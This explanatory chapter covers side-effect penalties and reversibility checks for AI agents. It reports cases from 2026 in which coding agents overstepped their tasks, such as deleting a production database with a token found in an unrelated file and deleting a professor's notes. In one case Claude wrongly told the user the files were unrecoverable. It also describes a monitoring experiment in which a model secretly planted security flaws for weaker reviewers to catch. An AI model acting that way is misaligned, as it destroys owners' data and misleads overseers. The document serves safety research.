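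Gridworlds with one vase can't show whether a penalty works when there are many things to damage. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid where a live cell survives only with two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes to life with exactly three. An agent moves among the cells and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn no points, but many are fragile, and one careless move can set off changes that spread.

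The side-effect score compares where the green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contrasts SafeLife with earlier gridworlds, whose levels each had a single, immediate side effect. SafeLife's levels are randomly generated, offer many chances to do damage, and let the consequences unfold over time.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. Assigning random scores to billions of states was impractical, so the researchers trained a neural network to compress the view of the board into a single number. The only extra goal was to make that number large. They compared the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

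| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near a source of random new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A single goal with no obvious meaning did surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the damage. They could not explain why four or eight goals did worse than one, even though more goals had helped in the small gridworlds.

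A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state led to fewer side effects in two of the four tasks, but it reduced the reward. Near the source of random cells, where the board changes whatever the agent does, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

The main results come from testing the agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. When the researchers used more levels, side effects tended to increase but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. At five times the usual final value of λ, which sets the penalty's strength, the penalized agent became more cautious. Above that, it stopped moving altogether.

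SafeLife can't show whether an agent protects what is irreplaceable, because its score treats all green patterns alike. Disturbing one adds about 4 points, whether the board has twenty more of the same shape or none. One set of levels comes close to testing irreversibility by placing the agent between patterns that grow back after a disturbance and patterns that don't. A safe agent should go through the ones that grow back. An extension could add rare and common patterns and score the loss of the last pattern of a kind separately.

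### What followed

The agents in these older experiments had little in common with today's. Each learned a single game from scratch and chose among a handful of moves. Current agents are language models that read files, write code and run commands. Nobody can list all the states of a company's network or compute exactly how well an agent could pursue a goal there.

Naiff and Goel describe two problems that remained in 2023. One is how to set the strength of the penalty. A designer could start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent becomes useful, but this assumes that some range of strengths makes the agent both useful and harmless, and that people would notice when the strength leaves that range. If a loss is irreversible, people may not learn that the penalty is too weak until the loss has happened.

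The other problem is that these penalties measure only what the agent itself can do. If an agent built a second program to do its work, the penalty would not count the power that program gained. The agent would still be penalized if the second program deleted the last copy of a file, because that would reduce the agent's own abilities. But an agent that deleted everyone else's copies and kept one for itself would lose no ability. The goal "at least one copy exists" has the same gap unless it specifies who must be able to open the copy.

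Researchers have since applied side-effect penalties to language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favours for one another, some of which can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

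*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea of a side effect to include reading information. In its tests, reading something can rule out a change the agent will need to make later, and the agent can't undo this within the task. The paper notes that recent evaluations of side effects focus on actions that change something and treat an unnecessary read as a wasted step at most.

### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

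Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change two parts of attainable utility preservation. They replace the extra goals with overseers, which can be anything that gives an action a score, such as a smaller language model asked whether a piece of code looks suspicious. They also stop fixing the penalty's strength in advance.

At each decision, the agent has several options, including a cautious fallback such as doing nothing. The penalty for an option adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the fallback. The agent chooses the option with the best value after subtracting λ times the penalty. Somebody then checks whether the choice did harm, and the strength changes:

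$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \tau)$$

The loss ℓ is 1 if the choice did harm and 0 if it did not, but it can also fall in between. The target τ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. (Overman and Bayati write the target as α, which is unrelated to the irreplaceability score.) With a target of 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful choice raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices therefore cancel one harmful choice, so the rate settles at one in twenty.

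They prove that the average loss can exceed the target only by an amount that shrinks as the agent makes more decisions, even if an adversary picks the situations. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.3 and the agent would always choose the fallback once λ reached 3, the excess is at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.1 after 11,000. The proof assumes that the fallback never does harm, that every other option gets some penalty and that someone observes each loss. Harm can be reported late, as when a company takes months to discover that an agent deleted the wrong archive, provided there is a limit on the delay. Longer delays allow a larger excess.

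The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The quickest fix, which never had a planted flaw, was the fallback.

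| Rule | Problems where the chosen fix had a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target throughout, but with a target of 5%, the agent solved only about a seventh as many extra problems as it did without a penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to any difference from the fallback, including fixes that the reviewers like better.

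The method worked well under sudden change. In one test, the chance of a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% for a hundred problems. The target flaw rate was 5%, and the method's rate during that period was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a rival method that adjusted a voting threshold.

In a text adventure from a benchmark of ethical choices, an agent without a penalty made avoidable violations in 21.5% of its steps. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9%, and the agent kept about nine-tenths of its reward. In a second game, the same target reduced the rate from 30% to 8.2%, but the agent lost about a quarter of its reward.

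Overman and Bayati also compared their method with attainable utility preservation with a fixed penalty strength. In the test, an agent crosses a grid where eight species live, with many animals in summer and few in winter. The agent does harm whenever it enters an occupied square. The fixed penalty has one extra goal for each species.

| Season | Penalty | Harm in 70 steps | Longest wait, in steps | Squares visited |
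|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Fixed | 88 | 24 | 34 |
| Summer | Adjusted | 61 | 14 | 24 |
| Winter | Fixed | 19 | 33 | 19 |
| Winter | Adjusted | 55 | 12 | 36 |

Over longer runs, both agents did harm in about 23% of steps, but the one with the adjusted penalty earned more reward (70 against 62). The paper interprets this as a better use of the same allowance. In the two short comparisons combined, however, the adjusted agent did slightly more harm (116 against 107). The loss it learns from is 1 whenever it harms anything, regardless of how many animals are in the square it enters or whether an animal is common or the last of its species.

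A target rate suits mistakes that people can repair or absorb. If an agent deletes files and the target is 5%, the method permits one bad deletion in twenty, and losing a manuscript counts the same as losing a cache. A graded loss could count the manuscript as worse, but λ would still rise only after the manuscript was deleted. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend separate checks on individual actions for those.

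## Data deleted by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, people reported several cases in which AI agents deleted data they should have left alone. Two have enough public detail to compare closely. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In November, Anthropic's model Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and lecture notes. Both owners got their data back only because a service they used had kept copies that the deletion didn't affect.

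### PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the day after the deletion, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup where programmers test changes before customers see them. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

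To do this, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database, the one customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

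Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could have chosen a token limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. These narrower tokens restrict which parts of an account a program can reach. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token that allows only changes to domains, so a token for the right project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

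The agent also had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted one against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them (git is a program that stores versions of code). It also said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rule it quoted had a gap. The rule covers git commands, and the agent deleted the volume with a web request. Whoever wrote the rule had the same difficulty as the designer of the virus-removing agent, who can't list every file the agent should leave alone.

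### Why the backups went too

PocketOS had backups, but Railway stored them in the same volume as the database. Railway's documentation page *Backups* still contained the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in December 2026. Such backups can restore yesterday's version of a corrupted table, but not a volume that has been lost entirely.

Abdelwahab gives a slightly different account of the backups, in which the request also marked them for deletion and so made them "look unavailable" to the customer. Whether or not a customer has set up any backups, Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups of their data at another site, in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used.

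| Copy of the bookings | Situation after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Production database | Deleted |
| Recent backups in the same volume | Unavailable to PocketOS |
| Backup from three months earlier | Available; PocketOS restored this first |
| Payment, calendar and email records | Available, but incomplete |
| Railway's off-site disaster backups | Intact, but PocketOS couldn't get at them |

The three-month-old backup was a poor substitute because the bookings that mattered most were recent. A copy that old would have been as good as the original for a manuscript finished the year before. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

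More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, then stepped in, and Crane announced on Sunday that Cooper had got the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The loss was therefore reversible all along, but for the companies handing out cars on Saturday it was irreversible in the relative sense, because they could not wait until the data came back.

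Backups that share a volume are less safe than they seem. If a disk has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing both copies is 1 in 100 when they are on the same disk, and 1 in 10,000 when they are on two disks that fail independently.

An irreplaceability score can contain the same error. Suppose a volume holds a database and its three backups, no other copies exist, and the target is to keep one copy. If a designer scores the database separately, the surplus is three copies and the database's alpha is 1/3, as if the three backups would survive the deletion. But the request deletes all four copies, so the item to score is the whole volume, whose alpha is 4/3, capped at 1. Scoring two halves of a species' range separately is the same mistake.

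On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that customers would have 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through its API, which programs use. Those deletions had previously taken effect immediately, while deletions made through the website could already be undone for 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups.

Railway's safeguards protect data against only one kind of deletion. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes what happened to another Railway customer after the PocketOS incident. A command inside the customer's database had deleted its tables but left the volume intact. The customer had read about the disaster backups and asked for one. The answer on Railway's forum was that the safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, and that Railway could not reverse a command that the database had carried out normally.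 For the business, losing the tables would be much the same as losing the volume. To know whether a copy would survive, an agent would have to consider how it was about to delete the data, as well as which data.

### The professor's notes

On 4 November, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces the message he found when he returned. Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted the final version of the autumn 2026 syllabus and a set of notes from 2023, and that nobody could restore them. It had found one incorrect page reference but had not edited the notes, and the deletion did nothing to advance the task.

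Claude was wrong that the files were beyond recovery. Baude recovered them through the file-storage service Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) adds that Baude confirmed getting everything back and that Claude had suggested trying Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which stores earlier versions of a file. The recovery through Dropbox is well supported, but only this secondary account names the feature, and Dropbox also lets users restore deleted files directly. The distinction matters little here because both features rely on data that Dropbox keeps on its own servers.

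A synchronised copy is not a sufficient backup, because a service that mirrors a folder also mirrors deletions. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* describes such a case from early 2026. The investor Nick Davidov let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, remove some temporary files, and it deleted a folder of family photographs. Apple's iCloud had already synchronised the deletion, the Trash was empty and Davidov had no separate backup. The photographs survived because Apple keeps deleted files for 30 days, but they would probably have been lost if Davidov had first looked for them two months later.

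The PocketOS agent and Claude each deleted something that their tasks did not require them to delete, without making sure that another copy existed. If Railway had kept no off-site backups, or if Baude had stored the notes only on a laptop, the same actions would have caused permanent losses. A penalty that applied only to permanent losses would have been zero in both cases, even though neither agent had done anything to make the loss recoverable.

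Whether an agent can delete a copy also depends on its access. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed how Claude was connected to Baude's files. An agent with access to Baude's Dropbox account might have been able to delete the stored versions too.

### Other deletions in 2026

In July, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, recounts how the agent ran a command that compares two database designs, and specified the live database as the disposable one that the command uses for testing. All 22 tables were emptied or gone within minutes, although the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The command's name includes "diff", for difference, and does not suggest deletion. Prisma, which makes the tool, explains that the command wipes the test database at the start of every run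 without asking.

In September, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Cross adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a copy of the project, but a folder in the copy was a link to the originals. The project's local version history was also lost, another case of a backup disappearing along with the files it was supposed to protect. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and nobody has independently verified it.

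### What the agents could have known

Before acting, the PocketOS agent could have looked up which environment the volume belonged to. It could also have read Railway's API documentation, which stated that the request would permanently delete the volume and all its data, and the page on backups, which stated that these would be deleted too. An agent that had read both pages would have concluded that no recent copy would survive.

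Acting on that conclusion would have been right, even though the disaster backups made it false. An agent could hardly have counted on a copy that a Railway employee did not mention when a customer asked. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the customer antjanlaban, who mentions no AI agent, made the same request and deleted the wrong volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban asked whether Railway had any snapshot at all, and the employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

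Claude was better able to find out whether Baude's files could be recovered. It suggested Dropbox after the deletion, so it could presumably have checked for a Dropbox copy before. If it had found the files in a Dropbox folder, it would still have needed to know whether the latest versions had finished uploading and how long Baude's account kept deleted files.

Some facts are harder to find than others. In the September case, the folder looked like part of the copy, so the agent would have had to check where the link led. In the July case, the danger was described in the documentation, from which Prisma quotes a warning not to set the real database as the test database.

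None of these agents needed a complete inventory of copies, because an agent can treat an item as the last copy if it can't find another that would survive its action. This will sometimes overstate the loss, as it would have for PocketOS, but the agent then only has to ask the user or spend a few minutes making a copy. Several groups are building tools that first sort actions by whether anyone can undo them.

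### What incident reports can't show

The rate of harm can't be calculated from these cases without knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident. Suppose people publicise 20 serious deletions in a year. That is one deletion in 50,000 tasks if agents carried out a million tasks involving files that year, and one in 50 million if they carried out a billion. Crane sees a pattern in several earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in which a user lost a dissertation after asking it to find duplicate articles. These incidents show that the PocketOS deletion was not unique, but not how often to expect another.

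Dramatic cases also get more publicity. Leib reports that Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. The customer who had made the same mistake by hand on 13 April got one reply on a support forum, and the thread records no recovery. That customer may have recovered the data some other way, or a viral post may get a quicker response from a chief executive. Someone who knew only the famous case would associate this mistake with AI agents and assume that Railway can fix it in half an hour.

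News sites choose stories that make good headlines, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, and don't cover an agent deleting a cache file. Some serious losses also go unreported because the owner hasn't noticed them yet. A designer therefore can't use the published cases to estimate what share of deleted items had a substitute, which is the figure that would matter most for weighting a penalty by irreplaceability.

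Incident databases have these problems too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists three reports on the July deletion, but the first is the developer's own Reddit post, and all three may rest on that one account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, records "significant data loss", although Crane had announced the recovery the day before. A researcher using such summaries to count permanent losses could easily include a loss that lasted only a weekend.

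The PocketOS case shows that one request can cause an owner to lose access to a database and its recent backups. Estimating how often this happens would require logs of ordinary tasks, including uneventful ones, that record what each agent deleted and whether another copy existed.

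## Checks on whether an agent's action can be undone

AI agents act on computers by sending requests to tools, programs that each do one kind of job, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Other software can inspect a request before the tool carries it out and, if nobody could undo the action, block it or make the agent wait for the user's approval. Unlike an impact penalty, which weighs a loss against the agent's reward, this check stops the action however much reward it would bring.

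### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts requests into five levels called Reversibility Classes. The software finds the level of each request and applies the rule for that level.

| Level | When it applies | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing, as when the agent reads a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The user can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
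| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to a state the user accepts as equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission |

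An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions. First, the earlier state must be fully recorded, either in a version history or in a copy made just before the action. Second, the user must be able to restore it without help from anyone else. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the off-site backups, so it was R3 at best. Baude could restore his notes himself, so his loss was closer to R1.

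The third condition makes any message to outsiders R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the recipients may already have read it. Other researchers have drawn similar scales but disagree about email. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also puts sending an email in its most serious category. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable for an email with the wrong meeting time, but a correction doesn't help if the email contained someone's medical records.

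R3 also covers every change to access, availability or physical state. The scale fits software better than machinery, because R3 taken literally would make a warehouse robot ask permission each time it pushed a box, even though it could push the box back.

### How a request gets its level

Waghmare and Sufi keep a registry that gives each tool a level based on the broadest effect it can have. Further rules can lower the level for particular requests. For example, a tool that runs any database command might be R4 in general but R0 for a simple query that only reads. Such a rule has to match a specific safe form. Checking that a command begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, isn't enough, because the query may call a function that changes something.

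By default, the software assigns R4, the strictest rating, to any request it doesn't recognise, including one that uses a tool nobody has classified. The worst result is an unnecessary request for approval. Lists of protected habitats have the opposite default, because they don't protect a beetle that nobody has discovered.

A company can also lower an action to R1 by arranging for a copy to be saved first. If the system can't confirm the copy before the action, the original level applies. The checking software doesn't make the copy or test whether it is complete, so the company is responsible for both. A saved copy can't lower the level of an action that also makes a payment or discloses information.

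### Half the labels changed on review

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 333 are R0. More than half of the other 203 are R4, while only 31 are R1. Waghmare and Sufi assigned these labels with the help of AI and still treat them as drafts.

Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and gave ratings for 148. Only 75 matched the registry, and most of the others were higher.

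| Level in the registry | Tools rated | Same level | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review's ratings matched the registry's at both ends of the scale but hardly ever at R1. This is a serious problem because R1 is the highest level at which the agent may act without asking. If the review is right, the registry would let agents freely use 30 tools that should require approval.

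The review is weak evidence, though. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong, because the AI had overlooked that a search tool could also write its results to a file. The comparison therefore can't establish which set of labels is more accurate, but it does show that the labels depend on assumptions, such as whether outsiders might see a change and who can reverse it. Those facts can differ between companies that use the same tool.

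The protocol also lets a tool's makers mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into levels for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the registry's levels. For 61 of those 118 tools, the difference would change whether the agent needs approval. The hints can't express compensation, so they never produce R2. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools, which also found that such hints are common but too coarse.

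### Undoing the agent's work can destroy someone else's

Even a complete copy doesn't guarantee a safe recovery. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file that a colleague may have edited afterward. The first restores the saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy with the two later versions and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

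| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole copy | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| The colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| The colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

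The results were the same for all four versions of the file they tried. When the first method erased the colleague's paragraph, the file matched the saved copy exactly, so a test based only on that match would have counted the erasure as a perfect recovery. Naiff and Goel had the same worry about agents that reverse old changes to a database.

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to its earlier state but also destroyed the new row, which might have been the only record of something.

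Other tests showed that the effects of the same request can be undone in one situation but not in another. The documented way to undo a saved change in git worked in ordinary cases, but if the user was in the middle of merging two versions of a project, it restored the files and lost git's record of the unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. It didn't restore text from an editor that supports formatting in any of the three browsers.

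These tests were small and used made-up files, and none involved two people editing at once. They still show that a label such as "restorable" needs conditions attached, and that a recovery should also preserve other people's later work.

### What approval requests cost

Each approval request takes up the user's time and delays the task. Users who get too many may start approving them without reading. A five-level scale should lead to fewer requests than requiring approval for every change, because it can allow the agent to make restorable changes without asking.

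Waghmare and Sufi tested this on the records of 1,209 ordinary tasks that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had carried out on two benchmarks. They counted how often each rule would have stopped the agent for approval across its 8,761 tool calls.

| Rule | Approval requests | Successful tasks with no approval request (of 770) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes | 1,904 | 119 |
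| Reversibility Classes, saving copies first | 1,903 | 120 |
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 312 |

The more elaborate check did not reduce the number of requests. It would have interrupted more than one in five of the agent's actions and about 85% of the tasks that had originally succeeded.

Most of the tasks were simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In all three, the two rules stopped the agents equally often, probably because the standard settings require approval at R2, R3 and R4, so the five levels lead to only two outcomes. The check avoids an approval request only when a change is R1, and the registry has few R1 tools. Saving copies first removed only one request, because it works only for private files and these agents worked on bookings and refunds.

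The difference of nine requests came from the other benchmark, which includes office work. The check also has a rule against leaks, which can require approval for opening a web page once the agent has read any data. This rule added 13 requests in a set of tasks involving the chat program Slack. Without it, the check would have made 1,891 requests, four fewer than the crude rule.

A budget might help more. The scheme lets users approve a limit for R2 actions in advance, such as €50 in cancellation fees, but the test didn't use one. The test also didn't measure how people respond to the requests, because it only counted the points where the software would have stopped.

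### POLAR: searching for a way back

A program can also try to work out how it would undo an action, instead of looking up a level. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with an expert-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. The list uses five kinds of relation, and each gives a step a score between 0 and 1.

| How the effect can be reversed | Example from airline bookings | Score of the step |
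|---|---|---|
| Another tool undoes it exactly | None | *w* |
| The same tool undoes it if a condition holds | Changing the number of bags | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action makes up for it at some loss | Changing a flight and paying the difference in price | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Not at all, because it uses something up | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
| Not at all, because it reaches the outside world | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

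Here *w* is the list-writer's confidence in the entry. When the agent proposes some actions, POLAR starts with the last one and works backwards, looking in the list for a step that would undo each. It also checks the current records to see whether any conditions hold. The sequence of undoing steps, π, gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the actions if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

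Suppose an agent tries to change the bags on a booking, which scores 0.99, and the flight, which scores 0.855. The sequence gets the lower score, 0.855, and POLAR allows it. If the agent also tries to email a certificate, the sequence's score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks the request. An average would be easier to get around. With the email included, the average is 0.62, but adding eight more harmless steps at 0.99 would raise it to 0.89 and allow the email to be sent.

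In practice the score was barely finer than a set of levels. All 979 sequences that POLAR approved in one set of runs scored 1, 0.99, 0.855 or 0.81. POLAR never carries out the undoing steps or simulates the world after the action, so an approved sequence is only a hypothesis about how to recover, and its reliability depends on the list. If the list omits the fact that a tool also sends an email, POLAR may approve an action that nobody can undo.

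Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on six fairly small models doing simulated customer service. Each model made 150 attempts in each field. The table gives the change in average reward, which runs from 0 to 1. The models are ordered by how well they handled airline tasks without POLAR.

| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
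| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models all improved on airline tasks, while the two stronger ones did worse in five of their six combinations.

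Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so this version refused almost every change, yet it raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent makes many wrong bookings, so it may do better when something stops it from booking.

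In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are listed as actions that reach the outside world. It blocked gpt-oss 120B's attempts to return an order 150 times. Customers often want to return orders, so blocking returns probably explains much of the lost reward. A version that asks the customer to confirm seems more suitable, but Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for their version.

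None of these figures measures harm prevented. Reward depends on whether the agent completed the task, and nobody labelled which of the 1,745 decisions POLAR blocked would have done damage. A check that prevented one disaster but refused a hundred harmless returns would score poorly on reward.

### OpenAI's rules and test results

Developers can also train the model itself to be careful. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes between misunderstanding a task and carrying it out badly. To avoid misunderstandings, the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. To limit mistakes in carrying out the task, it should control side effects. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves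 while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

Beyond these general aims, OpenAI gives its deployed agents a more specific confirmation policy. It lists actions that agents must stop and get the user's approval for, such as making purchases or sending certain messages.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, describes a test in which the agent must finish a task without overwriting the user's changes and data, which the testers deliberately put in its way. The largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, scored 0.83 for leaving the user's data alone, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored only 0.44 for leaving the data alone and also completing the task correctly. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them.

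After its release, GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files when it had full access to their computers. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and steering users towards safer settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which agents work in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy.

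| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unwanted outcomes, no policy | All unwanted outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The confirmation policy eliminated destructive actions in these tests for all the older models, and GPT-6 Astra took none even without it. That is an improvement, but a model with a measured rate of 0.0% may still take destructive actions occasionally. No failures in 300 attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%. OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. The rates also don't show how often the agents stopped to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*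 (2026) covers the models that followed in November.

A model trained to ask for confirmation can fail to do so when it uses unfamiliar tools. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models to get confirmation before destructive actions. Models that had never seen descriptions of the tools' effects learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and asked much less often when the tools were new. Adding the descriptions helped only a little. OpenAI's models are far larger and may generalise better, but agents will often encounter tools that their developers never tested.

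### Restoring a thing and replacing it

The checks in Reversibility Classes and POLAR depend on whether someone can restore the earlier state or take a further step to make up for the change. Neither check counts the remaining things that could serve the same purpose.

Suppose a laboratory robot uses up one of 500 tubes of salt solution, and later the last blood sample from an extinct frog. In POLAR, both actions score 0 because each uses something up for good, so no cut-off can separate them. If the robot has a tool for ordering more solution, the list-writer could record the order as compensation, and using the solution would then score above 0. Without such a tool, using the solution scores 0 even though 499 tubes remain.

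In Reversibility Classes, using up the frog's blood would be R4. Using the solution would be at least R3 because it changes physical state, so the robot would have to ask before using each tube, even if the laboratory could easily buy more. R2 comes closest to covering substitutes, because it applies when a further step can restore an equivalent state rather than the original. But even for digital items, such as single-use discount codes, that definition doesn't account for a substitute that is already at hand. Using a code would be R2 whether 499 codes were left or none, as long as the company could issue more.

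Zhai and colleagues give "deleted unique data without backup" as an example of an irreversible action. The word "unique" suggests that they had substitutes in mind, but the word isn't in their definition, which requires only that no compensation exists or that its cost would be prohibitive. Deleting one of two recordings of the same lecture could meet that definition, even if the other recording would do just as well.

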